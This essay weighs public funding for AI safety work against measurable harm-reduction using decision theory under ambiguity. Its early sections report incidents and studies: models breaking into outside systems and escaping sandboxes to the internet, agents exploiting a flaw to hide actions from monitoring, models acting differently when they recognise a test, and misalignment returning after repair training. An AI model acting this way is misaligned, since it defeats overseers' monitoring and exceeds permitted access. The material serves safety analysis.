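Developers can train a model not to deceive people and then test whether it deceives them less often. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, on small open models. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the work, reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score on deception tests and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The best method also worked on a test the agents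 had never seen and on a model 4.5 times larger.

The 85 per cent is probably too high, because it is the best result from roughly 150 methods, and some of its lead over the others will be luck. The comparison with humans is also uneven, since the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Even the larger model was tiny compared with the systems people worry about.

Anthropic has also published figures for its most capable models, in an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. It built a simulated security exercise that no model could solve without going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Extra alignment training may explain some of the fall, because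 in a separate test it reduced one of the faults behind the incidents, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. But the models differ in many other ways, and the older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 22 per cent, so using that model as the starting point would suggest that the problem had got worse.

Test results can also mislead if models notice that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, published a study of training against "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They found that models took fewer covert actions because they reasoned about being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, note that part of the improvement measured after training may therefore reflect models recognising tests. Anthropic's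 exercise suggests that tests can also overstate harmful behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one.

Reading a model's stated reasoning doesn't solve this. Heidari and colleagues examined the internal activity of six open models and found that it differed between test prompts and ordinary conversation. Given one prompt of each kind, their classifier would identify the test more than 70 per cent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test. Studies also disagree about how much this matters. Heidari and colleagues cite one in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour and another in which it made a model refuse harmful requests more often.

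Several experiments suggest that the training could backfire. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The repaired model gave almost none in standard tests, but harmful answers returned on two of eight questions when the instructions resembled its earlier coding data. The repair did help, but a developer could see the clean result and release a model that can still give harmful answers.

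*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on well-behaved examples from one subject area raised the rate of bad behaviour in the matching area, in all four models and all three pairs of areas tested. Broad alignment tests showed no considerable change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which covers 602 runs, reports that the effects of consistency training varied so much that the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

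These experiments used narrow training, mostly on small models, so they are weak evidence that a leading developer's full training programme makes its models worse. But they give an official enough reason not to assume that the effect must be positive because the training data looked good.

### Audits and outside evaluations

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses risks that depend on how a company uses its models internally, and recommends giving evaluators roughly the access employees have.

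There have been only a few attempts at this. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by the same two organisations found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

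These audits count the faults they find, but the count is hard to interpret because a long list could mean that the auditors were good or that the company was careless. Nobody has compared similar companies with and without audits. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but that audit checks compliance with the law, and a company could comply with a weak safety plan.

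Audits can also miss the most important faults. Anthropic says its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. It later replayed the incident through one of its monitors, which flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. An audit that checked only whether the monitor was running would have missed this fault.

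Outside evaluation may cause harm. All four Anthropic incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The exercises were connected to the internet by mistake, and the models ran without their usual security safeguards. The incidents are a reason to isolate tests properly, which Anthropic believes would have prevented them. A company or regulator could also relax other precautions after an evaluation finds no problems.

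### Pauses

For two weeks in August 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity monitored.

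In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming on 1 October.

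We know what OpenAI repaired, but not what would have happened without the pauses. The September escape shows that two weeks weren't enough to close every gap, but it doesn't prove that the August work was useless, because OpenAI still had many workloads to move to safer environments in August.

A two-week halt to all AI development would probably do little by itself. If the danger were spread evenly over ten years of development, the halt would remove about 0.4 per cent of it. Nearly all the benefit has to come from how people use the time, so a pause is hard to assess separately from the security work done during it.

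A pause could also backfire if it lets a less careful rival take the lead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's decision to pause with a competitor's decision to keep going. A two-week pause is unlikely to change who leads, but a year-long pause by one company might. A pause by all the leading companies would avoid the problem if each could check that the others had stopped. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day do that checking. If so, the value of an audit would depend partly on whether companies had agreed to a pause.

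### From a test result to the probability of catastrophe

Suppose programme C pays for training against deception. To estimate from a test result how much the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe, officials have to multiply several quantities. The figures below are illustrative, and only the first row is supported by any measurements.

| Link in the chain | Low | Best guess | High | Effect on the catastrophe, if later links are perfect |
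|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in deception in tests | 70% | 80% | 90% | 70 to 90% |
| Share of that fall that remains outside tests | 30% | 70% | 100% | 21 to 90% |
| Share that carries over to much more capable systems | 20% | 60% | 90% | 4 to 81% |
| Share of the danger that comes from deceptive AI at developers who use the training | 20% | 60% | 80% | 0.8 to 65% |

The best guesses multiply to 20 per cent, the effect we have assumed for C. But the high end of the range is 1.3 times the low end after the first link and 77 times after the fourth.

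The second link is uncertain for reasons besides test recognition. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that a model's score is weak evidence of how it will behave in a working product. In their test of three leading models, the same scaffold, meant to support the checking of answers, raised one model to the top score and left another's score unchanged. The fourth link depends on what the training leaves out. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examines 20,428 cases in which models broke public promises in games. In most cases, the models showed little stated awareness of deceiving anyone, so training aimed at deliberate deception might not affect this behavior.

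At a danger of 10 per cent, the top of the ministry's range, the lowest effect of 0.84 per cent reduces expected loss by less than 1 unit. Programme D reduces it by 6, so a ministry that follows the maxmin rule funds D. Better testing would hardly change this, because proving that the fall measured in tests was exactly 80 per cent would raise the lowest effect only to 0.96 per cent. Research into whether the training works outside tests or on more capable systems could raise it much more.

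An advocate of C can object that this calculation puts every link at its low end at once. If only one link can be at its low end while the others are at their best guesses, the lowest effect is 6.7 per cent. C then saves 6.7 units at the top of the range, and the ministry funds it. So the decision depends on whether several links could be low together. The second and third plausibly could, because a very capable system may be both better at recognising tests and harder to train. If those two are low and the others are at their best guesses, the effect is 2.9 per cent, and the ministry funds D.

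The table also leaves out the possibility that a measure backfires, because multiplying positive shares can't give a negative effect. Suppose C led companies to release models sooner, and that raised the danger by 5 per cent of its value. C would still cut the danger by about 16 per cent with the best guesses, but would raise it by about 4 per cent with the low end of each range.

### Asteroids as a contrast

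Some measures against extinction have better evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), call asteroid detection a "relatively robust" example. NASA's Spaceguard Survey began in 1996, and by 2012 it had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre across. The survey counts objects that could cause the disaster, whereas a deception test measures behaviour that may or may not lead to one.

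The later steps in the asteroid estimate are still assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1 per cent chance that an asteroid of 10 kilometres or more would cause extinction if it hit, and that deflection and preparation would cut this risk by 5 per cent. But finding an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit, so officials have less reason to worry about making things worse than they do with AI safety measures.

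In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent it in at least 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. They consider much lower figures unreasonable but admit this is contentious. Their 1 per cent minimum is based on judgment and is close to the low end of the chain above. It is enough for their argument because they count an enormous number of future lives, but it wouldn't be enough for the ministry, which counts a catastrophe as 1,000 units.

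Strong evidence that a remedy works isn't enough to justify funding it either. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the remaining chance of an asteroid of that size hitting Earth in the next century is 1 in 150 million. Even if every such impact caused a loss of 1,000 units, preventing them all would reduce the expected loss by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit.

### Programmes against documented harms have long-run effects too

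A defender of C can point out that officials have held it to a stricter standard than D. They know that D removes 6 units of fraud and similar harm, but they haven't measured its effect on the probability of catastrophe. D could raise that probability if less fraud led people to trust AI too much, or lower it if inspectors who learned to investigate fraud later enforced rules on dangerous systems.

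Greaves and MacAskill discuss a general version of this problem. Even a shopping trip can change which people are born centuries later, with consequences nobody can foresee. They argue that for trivial choices we have no reason to expect such effects to favour either option, so the effects cancel out in expected value. This argument applies to the purely random effects of D, but not to the effects on inspectors or public trust, because there we have some reason to expect a particular direction.

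How much these effects matter depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. With the ministry's figures and an effect of 0.8 per cent for C, maxmin would favour C only if D raised a 10 per cent danger to more than 10.5 per cent. It's hard to believe that a fraud programme would do that, but doubts of that size about C are reasonable. D's total effect is uncertain too, as the objection shows, but most of the gap between the programmes remains.

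The objection is much stronger if a catastrophe means losing a million units instead of 1,000, as it might for someone who counts future generations. At a 10 per cent probability, D's 6 units then equal a change of only 0.006 per cent in the size of the danger, and nobody can rule out that a fraud programme raises or lowers the danger by that much. Someone who values the future that highly can't treat D as the safe choice, and has to judge both programmes mainly by effects that nobody has measured.

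## Caring about the total outcome or about one's own effect

So far the ministry has judged each programme by the total loss society can expect. A minister might instead ask how much good her own budget did. If she relied only on her best guess, both approaches would lead to the same choice, because a programme that lowers the expected loss by 4 units does 4 units of good. If she dislikes ambiguity, judging by her own effect can reverse her choice.

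*Total-outcome ambiguity aversion* is aversion to ambiguity about how good or bad the world will be overall. *Difference-making ambiguity aversion* is aversion to ambiguity about how much good one's own action does. The two have different implications in the ministry's original problem, where programme C reliably cuts the danger by a fifth and only the probability of catastrophe is ambiguous. In the table, the good a programme does is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss, compared with funding neither programme.

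| | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 10% | Least favourable figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss with D | 5 | 24 | 104 | 104 |
| Total loss with C | 10.8 | 26 | 90 | 90 |
| Good done by D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Good done by C | 0.2 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |

Two maxmin ministries can agree on every number in the table and still choose differently. One that cares about the total outcome funds C, because 90 is a smaller loss than 104, while one that cares about its own effect funds D, because a certain 6 is better than a possible 0.2.

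The two ministries choose differently because they worry about different possibilities. The total-outcome ministry worries that AI is very dangerous, and C helps most in that case. The difference-making ministry worries that AI was nearly safe all along. Most people would call that good news, but it is this ministry's worst case because its money would have achieved almost nothing.

Under α-maxmin, greater pessimism therefore strengthens the case for C when the ministry judges by totals and weakens it when the ministry judges by its own effect. A ministry that judges by totals funds C if its pessimism weight is above about 0.29, and one that judges by its own effect funds C if the weight is below about 0.71. A moderately cautious ministry, with a weight of 0.5, would fund C either way.

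A maxmin ministry that judges by total outcomes can ignore the low end of its probability range. If it cares about its own effect instead, it has to defend its lowest estimate, because that estimate decides the choice as long as C can't backfire. If the probability of catastrophe might be only 0.1 per cent, C loses even if it removes the danger completely, because at that probability it does only 1 unit of good. If C removes only one-fifth of the danger, it wins only if every credible probability is above 3 per cent.

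### When both attitudes give the same advice

Suppose again that officials know the probability of catastrophe is 4 per cent but think C might cut it by anything from 0 to 40 per cent. Maxmin applied to total losses favoured D in this case. It also favours D when applied to the good each option does, because C does between 0 and 16 and D does 6.

The two measures agree because the ministry knows that its expected loss would be 50 if it funded neither programme. Each option's total is 50 minus the good it does, so both measures rank the options in the same order. Buchak's donor, who preferred the steady programme to insurance of unknown effect, knew the exact probability of the bad event, so the measures agree in her case too.

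An ambiguity-averse person will reject C if it might backfire, even when the danger is ambiguous, whether they care about the total outcome or about their own effect. In the worst case, C then leaves more total harm than D, and its own effect is harmful.

### Two donors and two urns

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) makes the main case against difference-making aversion. It starts from benevolence, which in its purest form means preferring one option to another exactly when the first is better. In its example, Jon can join a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, Jon will save 6 people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, he will save 2 and 1 will die. If Jon hopes for the severe landslide because he would save more people, he is hoping for a landslide that kills 13 more people.

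A ministry that regards a nearly safe world as its worst case resembles Jon. Neither can choose how bad the danger is, so a defender can say that their strange hopes do no harm. Greaves and colleagues therefore looked for cases where such preferences lead to worse choices.

In one of these cases, two donors, Bussaba and Rochana, each choose between Ellsberg's two urns. Bussaba wins if the ball drawn from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball drawn from hers is red. Only one ball is drawn from each urn, so if they pick the same urn they are betting on the same ball. Winning on the known urn saves 10 lives. Winning on the unknown urn does slightly more good, say the equivalent of 10.5 lives. Both donors think the chance of either colour in the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 per cent.

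At a 50 per cent chance, the unknown urn is worth 5.25 lives to each donor and the known urn is worth 5. But a donor who applies maxmin to her own effect puts her chance on the unknown urn at 40 per cent, which lowers its value to 4.2 lives. Both donors therefore pick the known urn, as would any donor with a pessimism weight above about 0.62.

| Lives saved in total | Rochana picks the known urn | Rochana picks the unknown urn |
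|---|---|---|
| Bussaba picks the known urn | 10 for certain | 0, 10, 10.5 or 20.5 |
| Bussaba picks the unknown urn | 0, 10, 10.5 or 20.5 | 10.5 for certain |

When both donors pick the known urn, exactly one of them wins, so they save 10 lives. If both had picked the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, but they would have saved 10.5 lives. Because each donor avoided ambiguity about her own bet, together they were certain to save fewer lives.

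Greaves and colleagues call this *strong collective defeat*. It occurs when people share the same beliefs about the world and yet every stable set of choices is certain to turn out worse than another set they could have chosen. A set of choices is stable if nobody wants to switch given what the others do. Greaves and colleagues prove that strong collective defeat can't happen to people who maximise expected utility and share the same values and beliefs.

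Donors who are cautious about the total can also end up betting on the known urn. If Bussaba expects Rochana to bet on it, switching to the unknown urn could lower the expected number of lives saved from 10 to 9.2. But if she expects Rochana to choose the unknown urn, she will want to do the same, so the two could solve the problem by agreeing to bet on it. Difference-making donors would each still prefer to bet on the known urn even after talking.

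We can build a similar case for AI. Two foundations in different countries can each afford one programme. They know that the danger is 4 per cent and that exactly one of two theories about its source is right. Each can fund the remedy for one theory or remove 6 units of documented harm at home for certain. A remedy saves 16 units if its theory is right and nothing if it's wrong. A foundation that applies maxmin to its own effect compares worst cases of 0 and 6, and chooses the documented harm. Together the foundations save 12 units, but they would have saved 16 for certain if each had funded a different remedy. Both know the danger, but neither knows what would happen without its own grant, because that depends on whether the other's remedy works.

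The foundations could avoid this by caring about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues accept that collective defeat can't occur within a group whose members are averse to risk in their joint effect. They then ask why the group should include only two donors rather than everyone, which would lead back towards caring about the total outcome.

They also have an argument that needs only one person, but it applies to risk aversion, where the odds are known. Suppose that without a donor's help, the world will contain 10 units of good if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 units either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. A donor who hates achieving nothing chooses A. But A gives the world an even chance of 20 or 10, and B gives it an even chance of 21 or 10, so B is plainly better for everyone else.

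Greaves and colleagues say that this argument has no counterpart for ambiguity aversion, so their case against difference-making ambiguity aversion depends on collective defeat. They admit that someone could deny that collective defeat conflicts with benevolence, though they find that position unattractive. Collective defeat is less of a concern for a ministry that acts alone and whose results don't combine with anyone else's in this way.

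### Does preventing extinction add ambiguity?

People who invoke ambiguity aversion against work to reduce extinction risk usually point out that nobody knows what such work achieves. Greaves and colleagues reply that this objection assumes the aversion concerns ambiguity in one's own effect rather than in the total outcome. Humanity's risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to think that trying to reduce it makes the total outcome more ambiguous.

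The ministry's figures mostly support them. If C reliably cuts the danger by a fifth, the range of expected total losses narrows. If C's effect could be anything from nothing to a 40 per cent cut, the range is 99.4 units, barely wider than the 99 with D. But if C could also raise the danger by 5 per cent, the range grows to 104.4 units, so officials can't assume that safety measures never make the total more ambiguous.

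C can lose even when it adds little ambiguity, because a maxmin ministry that judges by total outcomes funds D if C might do nothing. But funding C would not turn a world of known odds into one of unknown odds.

### Why someone might care about her own effect

Greaves and colleagues concede that difference-making aversion makes sense as a wish for a meaningful life. Someone who gives to a malaria charity and saves hundreds of children has done something significant. If she gives the same money to prevent extinction and it makes no difference, she may feel that she gave up her comforts for nothing. They don't claim that this wish is immoral, since morality may involve more than benevolence. They object to people who avoid ambiguity in their own effect while believing that they are only trying to do the most good. They argue that such people would find it more meaningful to be truly benevolent.

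A minister's case is different because she spends other people's money and has to account for it. If she funds D, she can show an audit committee how many cases of fraud fell. If she funds C and no catastrophe happens, she can't show whether C prevented one or whether none was coming. A rule that favours demonstrable results also makes it harder for officials to waste money on projects that nobody can check. These are good reasons to prefer measurable programmes, though a committee could also judge C by intermediate results, such as whether a test environment now keeps AI agents in. If a catastrophe did happen, the minister's record on fraud would do little to console the public.

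A defender might also say that looking only at one's own effect may be a useful shortcut, even for someone who cares about the total. A ministry usually knows more about its own effect than about the state of the world. It can estimate how much fraud D prevents without knowing how much good or harm the rest of the century will bring. But the shortcut fails for the ministry because the benefit of C depends on how dangerous the world is.

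### What counts as doing nothing?

To measure the difference an action makes, officials have to compare it with an alternative. Greaves and colleagues use "doing nothing", but only for the sake of argument. They note that if nobody can say clearly what doing nothing is, or why it should matter morally, that alone counts against attitudes that rely on it.

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is quite sympathetic to difference-making aversion but objects to the baseline. People who judge acts only by their consequences have no reason to treat inaction as special. If the baseline is instead whatever one is already doing, every change of plan looks risky, even cancelling a recurring donation. St Jules compares this to status quo bias.

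The ministry's choice between D and C depends heavily on the baseline. The table applies maxmin to the difference each programme makes, where the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1 and 10 per cent and C reliably cuts it by a fifth.

| Baseline | Difference made by D | Difference made by C | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry funds neither | 6 | 0.2 to 20 | D |
| D is already running | 0 | −5.8 to 14 | D |
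| C is already running | −14 to 5.8 | 0 | C |
| The ministry tosses a coin between D and C | −7 to 2.9 | −2.9 to 7 | C |

Two ministries with the same beliefs, budget and attitude would each keep the programme they inherited, whereas a ministry that judged by totals would fund C in all four cases. St Jules suggests a coin toss as a baseline that favours no option, since someone who couldn't tell her options apart would choose that way. But adding a third programme to the list changes this baseline, which could change how D compares with C. A difference-making ministry needs some reason for choosing one baseline, and having funded nothing before may only reflect when it opened.

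### How much the ranking of causes changes

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in October 2023, compares charitable causes under several attitudes to risk. It covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk, meaning threats of extinction or a similarly permanent loss. It models two kinds of existential risk project, one conservative and one riskier. The riskier kind has a higher expected benefit but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

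For such projects, "making a difference" can mean either lowering the probability of catastrophe or averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The ministry's figures of 6 and 0.2 use the first meaning. On the second, stricter meaning, a programme that cut a known danger of 4 per cent by a fifth would have a 99.2 per cent chance of making no difference.

The table gives the modelled benefit per $1,000, in years of healthy human life or their equivalent, adjusted for the donor's attitude. The figures are rounded because the original scores are powers of ten. Because the adjustments differ, the figures are easier to compare within a column than across a row, but a negative figure always means that the option is worse than doing nothing.

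| Donation | No aversion | Strong aversion to ambiguity about the effect on the probability of catastrophe | Moderate aversion to the risk of making no actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential risk project | 100,000 | −130,000 | −200,000 |
| Conservative existential risk project | 40,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 1,300 | 600 | 600 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 20 | 16 | 16 |

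The riskier project goes from best to worst in both columns. The conservative project is still the best under ambiguity aversion, and falls below zero only if it gets no credit for lowering a probability. A donor doesn't need an extreme attitude to risk to reject every existential risk project in the comparison. Someone who doesn't mind risk would give up saving 10 people for certain in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. A donor who demands at least a 3 per cent chance for the same trade would reject them all.

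All these figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check. The two existential risk rows assume that a project's effect lasts between 10,000 and 100,000 years. If the effect lasts only 100 to 1,000 years, the projects' expected benefit is similar to that of the cage-free campaigns. The hens' high score depends on estimates of how much a hen can suffer compared with a person. Rethink Priorities describes the models as works in progress that can't settle which cause is most cost-effective.

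The comparison also includes a model that evaluates total outcomes and gives extra weight to the worst states of the world. Without ambiguity aversion, this model still ranks the long-lasting existential risk projects ahead of the next best option by a factor of 5 to 100. Adding strong ambiguity aversion again makes the riskier project worse than doing nothing, because the project may backfire. So part of the shift comes from doubt about the remedy, not from the choice between evaluating total outcomes and evaluating one's own effect. Rethink Priorities found no decisive argument for any one decision theory and said it would calculate results under several.

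### When survival itself is the gamble

Caring about the total has favoured C because the ministry's worst outcome is the catastrophe that C makes less likely. If some other outcome could be worse than extinction, the advice may change. Pettigrew (2022) explores this in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* with a simple model of four possible futures, valued in years of extremely happy human life.

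| Future | Value | Probability if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation that makes extinction less likely by 1 in 100,000 makes each of the other futures more likely, in proportion to its probability. The long happy future is a hundred times more probable than the miserable one, so the donation adds about a billion units of expected value.

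Pettigrew then replaces expected utility with Buchak's rule, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes. He tests levels of caution slightly above that of someone indifferent between seeing about 35 new bird species for certain and an even chance of seeing 100 or none. At roughly this level, the weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, and the weight on the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so the rule ranks it below doing nothing, and ranks a donation that hastens extinction above both.

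Pettigrew takes no position on what to conclude, but he expects many readers to see the result as a reason to reject the assumption that value is total pleasure minus total pain. The result holds when the probability of extinction changes, but at this level of caution it reverses if the happy future is worth more than about two and a half times as much as he assumed. It also reverses quickly if the money that prevents extinction also makes good futures more likely than bad ones.

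Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that someone who fears a miserable future should work against its causes directly, for example by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the risk of misery by making good futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They add that nobody could bring about extinction by peaceful and voluntary means, and that violent means might make a miserable future more likely.

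Pettigrew's argument concerns known probabilities, but ambiguity aversion can lead to the same conclusion. In his model the happy and miserable futures are equally far from zero. A maxmin decision-maker would therefore rank preventing extinction below doing nothing if even one credible set of probabilities made the miserable future noticeably more likely than the happy one, which is hard to rule out for a future of a billion years. Total-outcome aversion supports programme C more securely if C also makes it less likely that AI leaves people alive but permanently under the control of a tyrant or a hostile system. The case for a programme that only kept humanity in existence would depend on an estimate of what that existence would be like.

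## How much to spend against the worst case

If the ministry concludes that caution favours programme C, it still has to decide how much to give up for it. Under maxmin expected utility, it should leave nearly 20 units of certain harm in place if necessary, which would alarm many people.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of choosing by the worst case. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought they should use maximin, the cruder rule that considers only worst outcomes. Rawls called this an unusual rule and defended it for situations with three features:

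1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. She cares very little about anything she might gain above the minimum that the rule guarantees her.
3. The options she rejects could lead to outcomes she could hardly accept.

He thought the rule was most suitable when all three held to the highest degree.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a precautionary principle under which people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that A paid the $100 in all but one of ten million cases might reasonably choose it. Under maximin, someone with no idea of the odds should choose B, because a slap is better than a bullet.

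Gardiner thought the principle fitted climate change and genetically modified crops. The legal scholar Sunstein remarks in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that the crops example now looks badly out of date, which is a reason to be careful when applying the principle to any particular technology. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the idea that one principle captures our intuitions about such cases and offers several precautionary practices instead. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) accepts worst-case reasoning but argues that risk aversion supports it better than ambiguity aversion does.

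### Does an AI catastrophe meet the conditions?

Rawls's condition about unacceptable outcomes is the easiest to meet, since hardly anyone could accept extinction. But a ban on advanced AI could also have an unacceptable worst case, because it might prevent the discovery of medicines that would have stopped a pandemic.

People disagree more about whether reliable probabilities are missing. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, treats AI as a known danger whose probability we don't know, even relative to other dangers. He says that experts who estimate it would readily admit they are guessing. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. A forecaster could reply that a range is still information. The ministry believes that the probability is below 10 per cent, and Rawls's choosers know much less than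 that about their place in society.

The condition about gains is the most problematic. Gardiner argued that it holds for climate change because the world economy can manage the costs of cutting emissions, though they are large. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments should care so little about those costs, which could include higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty. He says the same of AI, because eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Interest groups already argue about this trade-off in AI policy, with some advocating precaution and others a rival principle that favours innovation (Kaivanto, 2025, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*).

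The ministry would give up much less than that by funding C, but the loss still isn't trivial. Programme D would prevent 6 units of fraud and similar harm, which matters a great deal to the people who would otherwise lose their savings.

C also doesn't guarantee a minimum. Rawls's chooser gives up possible gains in return for a secure minimum, but C leaves up to an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. That is why maximin, applied literally to outcomes, favours D. Only something like a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI could offer a secure minimum, and a ban would sacrifice the most. So the policies that best satisfy Rawls's condition about gains can't rule out the worst case.

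We can avoid this problem by comparing worst expected losses instead of worst outcomes, as maxmin expected utility does. Rawls's conditions then help us decide how much caution is reasonable, even though none of them fully holds.

### How realistic must the threat be?

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic stops people from spending fortunes on every disaster someone can imagine. The philosopher Henry Shue has called a similar condition an "anti-paranoia requirement". Sunstein finds a puzzle in Gardiner's requirement, because we have to know that a threat's probability is very low to dismiss it as unrealistic, yet the principle is meant for cases where we have no probabilities. He suggests that Gardiner must mean to rule out threats whose chance we know is trivial, even though we know little else.

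A simple way to apply the requirement is to ignore any danger whose probability is below some cut-off. Stefánsson raises two problems with this, one of which is that small dangers add up. A regulator might approve many chemicals because each poses a trivial risk, although their combined risk is not trivial. The same could happen with AI. Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 0.9 per cent chance, and officials ignore any route with less than a 1 per cent chance. They would ignore all ten, although the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 8.6 per cent.

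The other problem is that a cut-off ignores how bad the outcome would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 units is an expected loss of 1 unit, which the ministry could reasonably leave alone. The same chance of losing a million units is an expected loss of 1,000. If there is no limit to how bad a catastrophe can be, any fixed cut-off could lead the ministry to disregard an arbitrarily large expected loss.

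A maxmin ministry needs a different kind of threshold, because it has to decide which probability estimates are credible as well as which events are. Most people who have studied the question would agree that an AI catastrophe is possible, but they can still disagree about whether 50 per cent belongs in the range. How much the ministry will sacrifice depends on that second judgment.

One sensible test of a probability estimate is to ask for the mechanism behind it. Someone who proposes 50 per cent would have to name the steps that lead to catastrophe and defend a high probability for each, and someone who proposes 0.1 per cent would have to say which step is so unlikely. This would exclude numbers that people give only to express alarm or contempt. It wouldn't produce an exact upper limit, because two people can describe the same steps and still give them different probabilities.

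### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are unknown, starting with the one he finds weakest.

One objection to maximin is that it is trivial. If people could remove a possible catastrophe for a dollar, they wouldn't need a philosophical principle to tell them to pay. Sunstein agrees that this is a danger for Rawls's version, because a person who cares little about the gains gives up almost nothing. To guide hard decisions, maximin has to apply when precautions are expensive, and then it is much less obviously right.

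Economists objected to Rawls that only someone infinitely averse to risk would use maximin. Suppose one option gives a 99.9999 per cent chance of a wonderful life and a tiny chance of a terrible one, while the other guarantees something between very bad and just short of terrible. Under maximin you would choose the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example supplies probabilities, and the rule is for people who have none. But he concedes that the objection has some force when people know that the probability of the worst case is within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent.

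The ministry does have a range, so the concession applies to it. Maxmin expected utility avoids the absurd result because it gives a small probability a small weight. If the range were 0.02 to 0.05 per cent, programme C would save at most 0.1 units and the ministry would fund D.

Milton Friedman held that unknown probabilities don't exist, following Savage, who inferred people's probabilities from their choices. Sunstein agrees that choices reveal something like probabilities, but notes that an observer could also infer them from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and nobody would say the dogs know the odds. Likewise, a ministry's decision to fund D is not evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

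Sunstein gives the most weight to the objection that such cases are rare. Regulators often have records to work from, and when they don't, they can usually give a range such as "above 1 per cent but below 5". He answers only that exotic cases do arise and that we face some now.

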